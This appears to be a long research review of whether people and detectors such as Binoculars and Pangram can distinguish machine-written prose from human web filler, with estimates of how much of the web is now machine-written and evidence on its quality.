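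Testing readers in the ordinary condition, where nothing prompts them to suspect a machine, would take far more people than testing alerted readers. If alerted readers suspect 40% of machine posts and 30% of filler, about 350 judgements of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If unprompted readers suspect only 4% of machine posts and 2% of filler, the same chance would require about 1,140 readers for each. No reader could take part twice, because the first round of questions may put them on the alert.

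If alerted readers suspected machine posts and filler equally often but seldom suspected good posts, that would support Dickson's side, because they would be recognising poor writing rather than machine writing. If they suspected machine posts much more often than filler, machine prose would have a recognisable style, and its success on the web would depend more on readers not looking for it. If they suspected all three equally, the quality of the human writing would do little to explain that success.

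A study should include enough people who write with chatbots every day to analyse them separately. They are the only identifiable group that has reliably recognised machine prose, and so far they have only distinguished it from professional journalism.

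## Whether software can tell machine prose from ordinary web prose

A detector can draw on far more examples than any reader has seen, so it can better test whether machine prose differs from ordinary web writing at all. If software can separate the two, they differ, even if readers don't notice. Some detectors measure how well a language model can predict a text, and others learn from examples that people have labelled as human or machine-written.

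### Measuring predictability

A program can run a language model over a text and record the probability the model gives to each actual next token. A token's "surprise" is minus the logarithm of its probability. In base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3. A text's log-perplexity is the average surprise of its tokens. Machine text tends to have a lower log-perplexity than human text because models mostly generate likely tokens.

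Log-perplexity is a poor test on its own because it also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Anyone who has read the request will expect the answer to mention both capybaras and black holes. A detector has only the answer, and without the request that combination is very unlikely. The text had a higher log-perplexity than the average human text, so a detector that used only log-perplexity would have classified it as human.

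Their own detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by estimating how surprising the text would be if a model had chosen the words. It uses two closely related models and works in three steps:

1. One model computes the surprise of each token in the text. The average is the log-perplexity.
2. At each position, the program also considers every token that could have come next. It averages one model's surprise at all these candidates, giving more weight to those that the other model considers likely. The average over the text is the log cross-perplexity.
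3. The program divides the log-perplexity by the log cross-perplexity and flags the text if the result is below 0.901.

In an invented example, a machine-written post about blenders has a log-perplexity of 2 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.5, a machine-written story about a capybara has 4 and 5, and a person's post has 3 and 3. No cutoff for log-perplexity can separate the person's post from the other two, because its value falls between theirs. Dividing log-perplexity by log cross-perplexity gives 0.8 for both machine texts and 1 for the human one, so the threshold of 0.901 sorts all three correctly. The real capybara text scored 0.73, which is also below the threshold.

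On news, creative writing and student essays, the detector Binoculars flagged more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts as machine-written, but only 0.01% of human ones. It had not been trained on any of ChatGPT's writing.

### Why formulaic writing could mislead it

A low ratio means the writer chose more likely words than a model would on average, and people can do that too. Suppose four words could come next, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and both models agree on these. A writer who chooses words at those odds has an average surprise of 1.75, while one who always takes the most likely word has a surprise of 1. The second writer's ratio is therefore 0.57, which is well within the machine range. Nobody writes quite like that, but a freelancer finishing three articles an hour may rely heavily on the first phrase that comes to mind.

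Repeated phrases hardly affect the ratio. Once a page has used the phrase "how to clean a blender" several times, "blender" is almost certain to follow "how to clean a", so its surprise and the average surprise of the candidate words are both close to zero.

Hans and colleagues found that texts the models had memorised could mislead Binoculars. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars classed three of the 11 famous texts they tried as machine-written. Standard wording that thousands of websites copy, such as a privacy notice, might also mislead it.

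People who write in a second language may also be mistaken for machines, because they tend to rely on common words. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Binoculars, by contrast, correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, and correcting the essays' grammar didn't change the result. The two studies used different essays, so they aren't directly comparable, but a detector evidently doesn't have to flag simple English.

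### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier learns to tell human from machine text by training on examples of both. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) explain in *EditLens* how they built one that also measures AI editing. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram Labs, a company that sells detectors.

1. They collected human texts from before 2022, including Amazon and Google reviews, news, stories and educational web articles.
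2. They had three chatbots write a counterpart to each text. They also had chatbots edit the human texts, using 303 different instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to rewriting.
3. They measured how far each edited text had moved from the original. One method compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning, and another counts how many phrases in the new version closely match phrases in the old one.
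4. They trained a language model to predict this measurement from the edited text alone, since someone checking a web page has no original to compare it with.

The training set had 60,000 examples, and the researchers estimate that the whole collection cost about $530 to make.

A classifier is trained by repeatedly comparing its predictions with the right answers and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error, so nobody has to tell it which features to look for. It might pick up on how often certain words appear. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as common.

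In principle, formulaic human writing is less of a problem for a classifier. If its training examples include many dull reviews labelled as human, it can learn that dullness isn't a sign of a machine. But it can also learn accidental features of its training examples, and it may do badly on writing unlike them.

EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of its test texts as human, AI-edited or machine-written. On a related measure that weights the three categories equally, its score fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on office emails, a type of writing missing from its training set, and to 0.850 on text from an unfamiliar model. Both drops are modest, but the two tests used clean texts without the menus and footers of a real web page.

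### The theoretical limit

"Wash the jug by hand and let it dry" could come from a person or a model, and no detector can tell which from those words alone. The more often people and models produce the same texts, the worse even the best possible detector will do.

The usual measure of a detector's overall performance is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

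The limit on AUROC depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, such as all those containing "notably", a machine text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to the set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if machines produce each text as often as people do, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

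The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this to derive a limit for any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula comes from a graph of sensitivity against the false-positive rate. The best possible line starts at a sensitivity of TV and reaches 1 when the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. The AUROC is the area under this line. The part of the square above the line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same as the formula.

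If TV is 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 21% of machine texts. If TV is 0.9, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995, and a detector with the same false-positive rate could catch at most 91%.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* estimates that the statistical difference between human and machine text, measured as total variation (TV), shrinks as language models improve, and concludes that detection will become harder. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a small difference can still be enough for detection if there is more text to examine.

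Suppose that 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones have some feature, and that they differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) for a single sentence is then 0.2, and the best guess about its author is right 60% of the time. For a text of 25 independent sentences, guessing "machine" if at least 13 have the feature and "human" otherwise is right about 85% of the time. With 101 sentences and a cutoff of 51, the guess is right about 98% of the time. TV for the 25-sentence text is about 0.69, which raises the limit on AUROC from 0.68 for a single sentence to 0.95.

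Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, unless human and machine text are exactly alike, the total variation distance (TV) between them approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC rises with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If that distance is half as large, detection takes about four times as much text. The real gain from more text is smaller because sentences in the same post aren't independent. Examining a whole blog rather than one post may help if the same person or model wrote all of it.

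The formula doesn't give the size of TV for web filler. If filler and machine prose were indistinguishable, TV would be 0 and no detector could do better than guessing. If a detector does better, TV is at least its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate.

### A test on ordinary web pages

Visokay and colleagues ran the best test on real pages, using samples from 30 Common Crawl snapshots taken before 2022. They tested Binoculars and open Pangram, a freely available version of the EditLens classifier, with both set to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a standard collection. Language models had written very little of the web by the time of the snapshots, so the researchers counted every flagged page as a false positive.

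Both detectors did worse on the web. The table gives the share of pages from before 2022 that each wrongly flagged. All rows except the last cover English-only pages.

| Pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages (1.34 million) | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters of text | 3.7% | 6.9% |
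| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English mixed with another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Open Pangram's false flags clustered on particular sites. Visokay and colleagues take this as a sign that site templates (the menus, footers and other material repeated from page to page) triggered them. The 28.5% rate on bilingual pages fits this explanation, because a page can count as bilingual merely for having a menu in a second language. The high rate on long pages also fits, since more prose should make it easier to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the page. Binoculars did make fewer mistakes on longer pages.

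Binoculars made fewer mistakes on .com sites than on university and government ones, which suggests that formulaic commercial prose was not its main problem. The .com category is very broad, though, and page length may explain some of the difference.

The two detectors also showed no tendency to make mistakes on the same pages. In a larger set that included bilingual pages, they flagged the same 5,278 pages out of 1.77 million, compared with 5,422 expected by chance. If a large class of human pages read like machine prose, it would probably have misled both detectors more often.

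Visokay and colleagues then tried Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, on 670 random pages from each snapshot, or 20,100 in all. It flagged two pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged in the same sample.

Two flags in 20,100 is about one in 10,000, which is close to the company's own figure. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) put the false-positive rate at 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000, in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*. With so few flags, the difference may be chance. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, they measured the rate on a million English samples from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The technical report also gives a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures must come from different tests, because a detector with such low error rates on a single test would have an AUROC above 0.996.

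How much text a detector flags also depends on its threshold. In an August 2026 study of web pages, Pew Research Center adjusted open Pangram so that its results closely matched those of Pangram 3.3, an earlier commercial version. After the adjustment, open Pangram flagged only around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release.

### How much machine text the detectors caught

A low false-positive rate proves little by itself, since a detector that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero. Visokay and colleagues also measured the share of machine texts that detectors flagged in several collections, including RAID, which consists largely of text from models of around 2023. Open Pangram flagged 72.0% of RAID's English machine texts, and Binoculars flagged 72.7%. The researchers don't give a figure for Pangram 4 in the main text, but its overlap with open Pangram implies about 87%.

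The two methods differed much more on essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%. A person's contribution may make the words less predictable while leaving enough of the model's style for a classifier to recognise.

Binoculars seems to do even worse on recent web pages. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged. Some of open Pangram's flags were presumably false, but Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that most of the gap comes from Binoculars missing machine text. They also estimate that Binoculars performs close to chance on many types of page.

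The predictability of much recent machine and AI-edited text seems to fall within the range of ordinary human-written pages, which gives some support to the idea that machine prose blends in with the web. But a classifier trained on examples can still separate the two, so they must differ in other ways.

### Whether this applies to filler

If web filler were indistinguishable from machine prose, a detector that flags 87% of machine texts would also flag about 87% of filler. Pangram 4 flagged a far smaller share of ordinary pages. Its results imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.87 between RAID's machine texts and the pages from before 2022. Some of that distance may come from the two sets' different subjects or from their layout.

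Pangram 4 falsely flagged only two pages, so it can't have flagged much of the filler in the sample unless filler was very rare. Bevendorff and colleagues found affiliate links on 2.35% of popular English pages. At the same rate, about 360 of the 15,376 pages that Pangram 4 checked as English would have had them. Even if both false flags were on those pages, Pangram 4 would have flagged only 0.6% of the pages with affiliate links. The calculation is rough, because Visokay and colleagues deliberately sampled more pages from well-connected sites, which may carry less filler, and a page with an affiliate link isn't necessarily filler.

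More seriously, Pangram 4's training data may have included similar pages. EditLens's training examples of human writing included old reviews and web articles, and anyone can download the Common Crawl archive. If a detector had memorised some of the test pages as human, it would seem more accurate than it is.

Training a detector on pages similar to the test pages is less of a problem than training it on identical ones. If machine prose and filler didn't differ, studying millions of examples of filler wouldn't help a detector classify pages it had never seen. Training on similar pages can therefore explain why Pangram 4 did well, but only because machine prose and filler do differ.

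Private texts offer a check on memorisation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT came out, most of which presumably never appeared online. Both detectors very rarely labelled a human essay "AI". Pangram made many more mistakes when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". GPTZero made only somewhat more, but its false-positive rate rose about tenfold when they also accepted less confident labels. Admissions essays are fairly formulaic, though applicants usually try much harder than someone earning $15 an article.

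None of this shows whether these detectors would have flagged Porr's blog. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars flagged 92% of a collection of GPT-3 texts, but those were responses to instructions, whereas Porr's posts were lightly edited continuations of his own openings.

### Tests on reviews, blogs and résumés

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on passages of similar length and content written by four models. Both researchers are at the University of Chicago and declare no conflict of interest. The table gives false-positive rates for the types of text closest to ordinary web writing.

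| Human texts | Pangram | Originality | GPTZero | RoBERTa (free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Amazon reviews | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 30.6% |
| 100 restaurant reviews | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 51.8% |
| 200 blog passages | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 64.9% |
| 300 news articles | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 77.8% |
| 192 résumés | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69.1% |

These rates overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and each type of text after seeing the results. When they used a threshold of 0.5 for everything, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on which model wrote them. Originality wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

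Résumés are among the most formulaic kinds of human writing, and nearly all of them use the same headings and stock phrases. The commercial detectors still made almost no mistakes on them. The detectors may have relied partly on names, dates and employers, which are specific details that filler often lacks.

Classifiers can become very inaccurate when they are out of date. The free detector, trained on text from GPT-2, labelled 95% of the human passages as machine-written at the common threshold of 0.5.

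Short reviews are harder for software to classify, as the theory predicts, but much less so than for people. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of those written by humans and missed at most 1.5% of those written by any one model. The readers in Meng and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance on Amazon reviews of roughly that length. The two studies used different models and instructions, but even very short reviews seem to contain differences that readers don't notice.

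Independent tests are useful partly because companies also test their competitors. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives its competitor Originality a false-positive rate of 9.24%, while Jabarian and Imas found no more than 2.2% for any type of text. The two tests used different texts, and Originality may have improved between them.

The human passages in the independent audit came from public collections, so the detectors may have trained on some of them. The audit also has no affiliate copy, content-farm articles or advertising, and customer reviews are a poor substitute. A fair test would compare a few thousand content-farm and affiliate pages from before 2020, with the templates stripped out, with machine-written pages under the same titles.

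According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation says the detector isn't meant for AI translations. If a person writes an article about boat ownership and software translates it into eight languages, a flag on one translation doesn't show that a machine wrote the original.

### What a flag is worth

The base rate makes a large difference when someone runs open Pangram on real pages, at a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages were machine-written or AI-edited in August 2026. Their estimate for pages on .edu sites is 6.1%.

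| | English-only pages | .edu pages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written or AI-edited | 3,280 | 610 |
| Correctly flagged (72%) | 2,362 | 439 |
| Written by people alone | 6,720 | 9,390 |
| Wrongly flagged (4.5%) | 302 | 423 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 51% |

Both columns use the same detector, but a flag on a university page is right only slightly more than half the time. That estimate is somewhat too low, because open Pangram made fewer mistakes on .edu sites. At the 2.2% false positive rate measured there, it would wrongly flag 207 pages, and 68% of its flags would be right. The sensitivity is also uncertain, because it was measured on fully machine-written texts by older models, while the pages include edited text and text from newer models.

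Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false flags. Open Pangram and Binoculars agreed in flagging only 0.3% of the English and bilingual pages from before 2022, and 58% of the machine texts on RAID. At those rates, 93% of the joint flags on .edu pages would be correct. But Binoculars misses so much of the machine text on recent pages that requiring agreement would probably catch far less than 58% of it.

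A more accurate detector makes the base rate less important. If Pangram 4 catches 87% of machine text and wrongly flags one human page in 10,000, it would correctly flag about 531 of the .edu pages and wrongly flag about one. These counts depend heavily on a false-positive rate estimated from two flags, and on the .edu pages resembling those in the test. People can also disguise machine text to avoid detection.

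A detector's score can't replace this calculation. Pangram 4 reports a confidence level for each label, but according to eesel AI, its documentation warns that this is not a calibrated probability. "High" confidence therefore doesn't mean, for example, a 95% chance that the label is right.

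## Whether machine text is worse than the filler it joins, and how much there is

Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The best estimate for August 2026 is about 24% of web pages, including pages that a person wrote and a model revised. Researchers know much less about whether these pages are worse than the human-written filler around them.

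### Counting the pages

The 24% comes from Visokay and colleagues, who analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. They sampled enough pages from each tier to compare them, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of text, not counting menus and footers. They ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on those in English. A statistical model then corrected for false flags and missed machine text, and reweighted the results to match each snapshot as a whole.

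The estimate for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a margin of less than one percentage point either way. That margin assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, after 2021. In a small pilot that let accuracy change gradually, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, because a rise in flags can come from more machine text or from more detector mistakes. The data weren't enough to tell which version was right. The lower figures would require machine text to have declined recently, which seems unlikely.

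Machine-written and AI-edited text is most common on obscure sites. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, and on 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two least-linked tiers contain about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase in such text since December 2021.

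Someone who moved around the web by following links would therefore come across less machine text than the 24% figure suggests. The most central tier has about 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank, which approximates how much time such a person would spend there. Weighting the tiers by PageRank lowers the share to roughly 16% to 21%. Real readers also arrive from search engines and apps, so this is only a rough guide to what they see.

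The other large count is Bestvater, Smith and colleagues' (2026) *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study of 490,000 English pages. They also used Common Crawl and open Pangram, but found signs of AI on only 10% of pages in July 2026.

| Pages | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.8% (English-only) | 10% |
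| .com sites | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org sites | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Both studies found several times as much machine text on commercial sites as on university and government ones, though the site-type rows cover all languages in the first study and only English in the second. Pew's .gov figure also amounts to about five pages out of 669.

### Why one estimate is three times the other

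Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but this seems to explain little of the gap. Although open Pangram caught only 72% of the machine texts in one standard test, the results of Visokay and colleagues' model imply that it catches about 93% or more of the English web pages that contain machine text. If it still wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, it would have flagged 34% to 36% of English-only pages in August 2026, and correcting for its errors lowers that only to 32.8%.

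The text given to the detector matters more. Only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl have the 500 characters of main text that Visokay and colleagues required. Pew Research Center included shorter pages and gave the detector all the text in the body of each page. Pew's total therefore includes login pages, which have no prose for a model to write, and the detector may miss a short machine-written article among menus and footers that people wrote.

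Visokay and colleagues estimate that if they had counted all English pages and left the menus in, the same detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of them. They say this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

Pew's stricter threshold may explain some of the remaining difference, because it produced fewer false flags and probably missed more machine text. Pew's sample may also have included pages that mix English with another language, for which Visokay and colleagues estimated 20.2%. Nobody has run both procedures on the same pages, so the size of these effects is unknown.

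The higher figure is more relevant to a dispute about prose because it leaves out pages with hardly any. About a third of English pages with at least a paragraph of text seem to contain some machine writing. Visokay and colleagues don't report how many of these pages a model wrote entirely.

### New pages

A page from 2015 is unlikely to contain machine text unless someone has rewritten it, so machine text is more common among new pages. In Pew's July 2026 sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a typical sample have a date, and news stories and blog posts may be overrepresented among them.

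For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive. They also arrived at 35%, as the share of newly published sites in mid-2025 that were machine-written or AI-assisted. Pew treats the two results as broadly in line, but they are a year apart and Pew counted pages rather than sites.

The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search optimisation, took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The share of new articles that were mainly machine-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and about 50% in early 2025, then stayed there for five quarters. The detectors flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, so false positives can't explain much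 of that share. But "mainly machine-written" can include AI-assisted text, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI only to outline or edit an article.

Graphite's plateau is hard to reconcile with the growth that Visokay and colleagues found. They estimate that the share of all pages with machine text rose by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the share of new pages that are machine-written stays the same, growth in the overall share should slow. For example, if a fifth of all pages are new each year, half of the new ones are machine-written, and machine text starts at 10% of the total, the overall share rises by 8 points in the first year, to 18%, and by 6.4 points in the second, to 24.4%.

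Both findings can be right if machine text has kept spreading on pages that aren't articles, such as product and service descriptions, or if publishers have been adding and rewriting pages faster. The apparent acceleration could also come partly from changes in the detectors' accuracy.

### Replacing filler or spreading beyond it

If content farms had only replaced their freelancers with a model, the web would contain about as much filler as before. The best evidence on this comes from *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a search for whole sites whose prose is mostly machine-written. It runs the detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and classifies the site from the spread of scores, so a few misjudged pages don't decide the result. Of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the archive in the second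 half of 2022 and 20.9% among those that first appeared in early 2026.

These are minimum figures. When the researchers built 67 new sites in September 2026 with an AI tool from the website company Wix, their method missed every one, because Binoculars often fails to recognise text by the newest models.

Some existing sites have switched to machine text. On 4,774 of the 34,172 sites with dated pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, at least three-quarters of the newer pages looked more machine-like than three-quarters of the older ones. Shuffling the dates at random produced only 334 such sites on average. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics, but its typical post shrank from 474 words to 373 and became more formulaic.

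That looks like replacement, but sites also publish more after they switch to machine text. Among established sites that turned up in search results, He and Govindan found that the mostly machine-written ones typically had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it. Other sites typically had 0.7 times as many.

Some operations are old-style content farms on a larger scale. One group of 18 sites, which all earn advertising revenue through the same account, has published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every post to a single invented author. At Demand Media's rate of $15 an article, those posts would have cost over $4 million. Another group of 32 sites carries no advertising but links to sites that pay for links to improve their search ranking. Spammers used spun text for the same purpose.

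But many of the mostly machine-written sites belong to plumbers, clinics and other ordinary businesses. About 80% had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 60% of other sites. Personal sites and those of organisations were rarely machine-written. A plumber who would never have paid a freelancer for an article on noisy pipes can now get one for almost nothing, so machine text may be adding filler in places that previously had little.

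Affiliate copy can't account for much of the total either. Even if a model had written every page with affiliate links, and such pages were as common in Common Crawl as in Bevendorff and colleagues' collection, they would make up only about 7% of the English-only pages with machine text (2.35 / 32.8).

Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. The audit, led by Jenna Russell, who also ran the experiment with expert readers, found signs of AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly in small local papers.

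Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, calls the split between commercial and institutional sites a map of "where writing is a cost rather than a purpose". (She isn't the Constantin who skimmed the GPT-2 samples.) Her explanation fits the plumbers and the egg posts, but government and university sites may also show less AI text because more of their pages are old. Visokay and colleagues found a gap of 19 points between .com and .gov after adjusting for language, length and how well linked a site is, but they didn't adjust for the age of the pages.

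### What turns up in search results

To sample what people see when they look for advice, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025, using titles from the advice site wikiHow. At least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the top ten for 44% of the queries. Overall, 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. These sites ranked only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 rather than 11.

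Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that 14% of the articles ranking in Google were machine-written, and that these tended to rank lower than human-written ones. Graphite concludes that machine text "does not perform" in search and suspects that publishers noticed, which would explain the plateau in new articles.

The comparison behind this conclusion is biased against machine text. Half of *new* articles are machine-written, but the articles that rank in Google also include old ones, which people wrote. If 30% of ranking articles were new and Google ignored who or what wrote them, about 15% of ranking articles would be machine-written. For a fair comparison, Graphite would need to look at articles of the same age on the same subject. It also didn't measure traffic, and because it sells search optimisation, it has an interest in what its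 customers believe about machine text.

### What counts as slop

People often call bad machine text "slop", but the word has no settled definition. Dataconomy, reporting on an earlier version of Graphite's study, used "AI slop" for any article that was at least half machine-written. By this definition, a correct and useful article is slop if a model wrote it, while the cake-butterfly instructions are not, because a freelancer wrote them. We can use the definition to count machine-written articles but not to find out whether they are bad, because calling them all slop assumes that they are.

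It also counts detector errors as slop. According to Dataconomy, about 10% of new articles were already AI-generated before ChatGPT came out. Most of those were probably false positives, given that the three detectors in Graphite's later study flagged fewer than 2% of articles from that period.

To be useful in the dispute over Porr's blog, a definition of slop would have to leave out who wrote the text. Slop could mean text that contains factual errors, repeats what other pages already say, or doesn't answer the question in its title. Judges could then apply the same test to a freelancer's work and a model's. Madler's *SlopShape* doesn't provide such a test, because it measures how posts are structured, not whether they are useful.

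### Accuracy, variety and tone

Dolezal and colleagues tested what machine text is doing to the web as a whole. They took 33 monthly samples of English-language sites, from August 2022 to May 2025, and used an earlier commercial version of Pangram to find the machine text, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. They tested six common fears, which *What Does AI Generated Text Mean For The Enterprise* lists:

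- more factual errors
- fewer links to other sites
- longer text with less information in it
- the loss of distinctive writing styles
- pages that resemble one another more in meaning
- a more positive tone

Only the last two had statistical support. Dolezal and colleagues report no significant evidence that the growth of machine text made the web less accurate or its style less varied, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026).

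The accuracy result matters most to people who put quality first, but it is easy to read too much into it. It concerns the web as a whole as machine text becomes more common, and a real difference between machine and human pages would be hard to see at that level. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 30% of machine pages and 20% of human pages contain a serious error. When machine text grows from nothing to 35% of new sites, the overall error rate rises only from 20% to 23.5%. Researchers would need to check about 2,200 pages from before and 2,200 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Comparing machine pages with human pages directly would require about 290 of each for the same chance of detecting the difference.

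Machine pages could therefore be noticeably less accurate, despite the lack of significant evidence. But the results count against the idea that most machine pages contain serious errors and few human ones do, because the overall rate would then have risen by much more than 3.5 points.

The result on meaning supports the worry that machine text makes training data less varied. It may also matter to readers, since someone who opens five pages about cleaning a blender hopes each will mention something the others left out. But human filler was repetitive too, because content farms wrote for the same search phrases. The finding therefore doesn't show that machine pages are more alike than the filler they joined.

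More positive text isn't necessarily worse, but it is in a review, where the reader needs to know if the jug leaks. Affiliate copy written by people tended to be positive too, though, and again nobody has compared it with machine text.

Pew's word counts seem to conflict with the finding on style. Bestvater and colleagues looked at pages published since ChatGPT's release and found that, since early 2023, em dashes had become about twice as frequent, commas before the last item of a list had risen 63%, and a set of words that models use especially often had more than doubled. But a few habits can spread without making writing less varied overall. Pew's list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", and about two-thirds of the increase in the listed words came between the first and second halves of 2023. The early figures can only include pages that were then a few months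 old, so they may rest on a small and unusual sample.

### Whether readers respond differently

Votes come from people reading in ordinary conditions, though Porr's blog showed that they are a poor measure of quality. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 9 million long comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They flagged a comment only if their detector's confidence was at least 99%. Machine text was rare by this standard, peaking at 8.5% of long comments in a forum for teenagers in February 2023.

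They then compared each comment's score, its votes in favour minus its votes against, with the scores of human comments from the same community in the same month, because a joke in a busy forum collects more votes than an answer in a quiet one. Machine comments scored about as well as human ones, and in a few cases better. They were also warmer and contained more praise for people, which may have helped.

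The strict threshold makes the flags more trustworthy, but it makes the comparison less reliable because any machine comment the detector missed went into the human group, which would make the two groups look more alike. The result also covers only comments of at least 250 tokens, or nearly 200 words. People who write that much on Reddit are usually trying to say something, so their comments are a tougher comparison than content-farm articles, but they also serve a different purpose.

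He and Govindan found that 3.1% of mostly machine-written sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and the gap held within every category of site. The owners seem to expect income from single visits rather than from returning readers. That may mean that readers don't like the sites enough to return, or that the owners never tried to find out whether they would.

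### Comparing pages that do the same job

Dickson's side of the dispute predicts that machine pages are about as good as the human filler they replace. Testing this requires comparing machine and human pages with the same purpose and measuring their quality, but each existing study does only one of these.

| Evidence | What it compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New sites as machine text spreads | Accuracy, variety and tone |
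| La Cava and colleagues | Comments in the same community and month | Votes |
| He and Govindan, Bing results | Sites found with the same set of how-to queries | Search position |
| He and Govindan, sites that switched | The same site before and after ChatGPT | How machine-like the text is |
| Madler | Company blog posts written from the same brief | Structure |

Sites that switched from human to machine writing offer the most promising comparison. When such a site keeps its name, subject and way of making money, its human and machine pages have nearly the same purpose, and there are thousands of these sites. So far, the evidence on how their posts changed consists mostly of detector scores and the finding that posts on the employee-benefits site got shorter.

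Researchers could pick a few hundred of these sites and take one post from before the switch and one from after it on the same subject. They would need a stronger detector to confirm which posts were machine-written. Judges who didn't know the dates would check the factual claims, note whether each post gave the information its title promised, and look for anything that other pages on the subject lacked. The judges would need to assess old posts by what was true at the time, or the human posts would lose marks for information that has since gone out of date.

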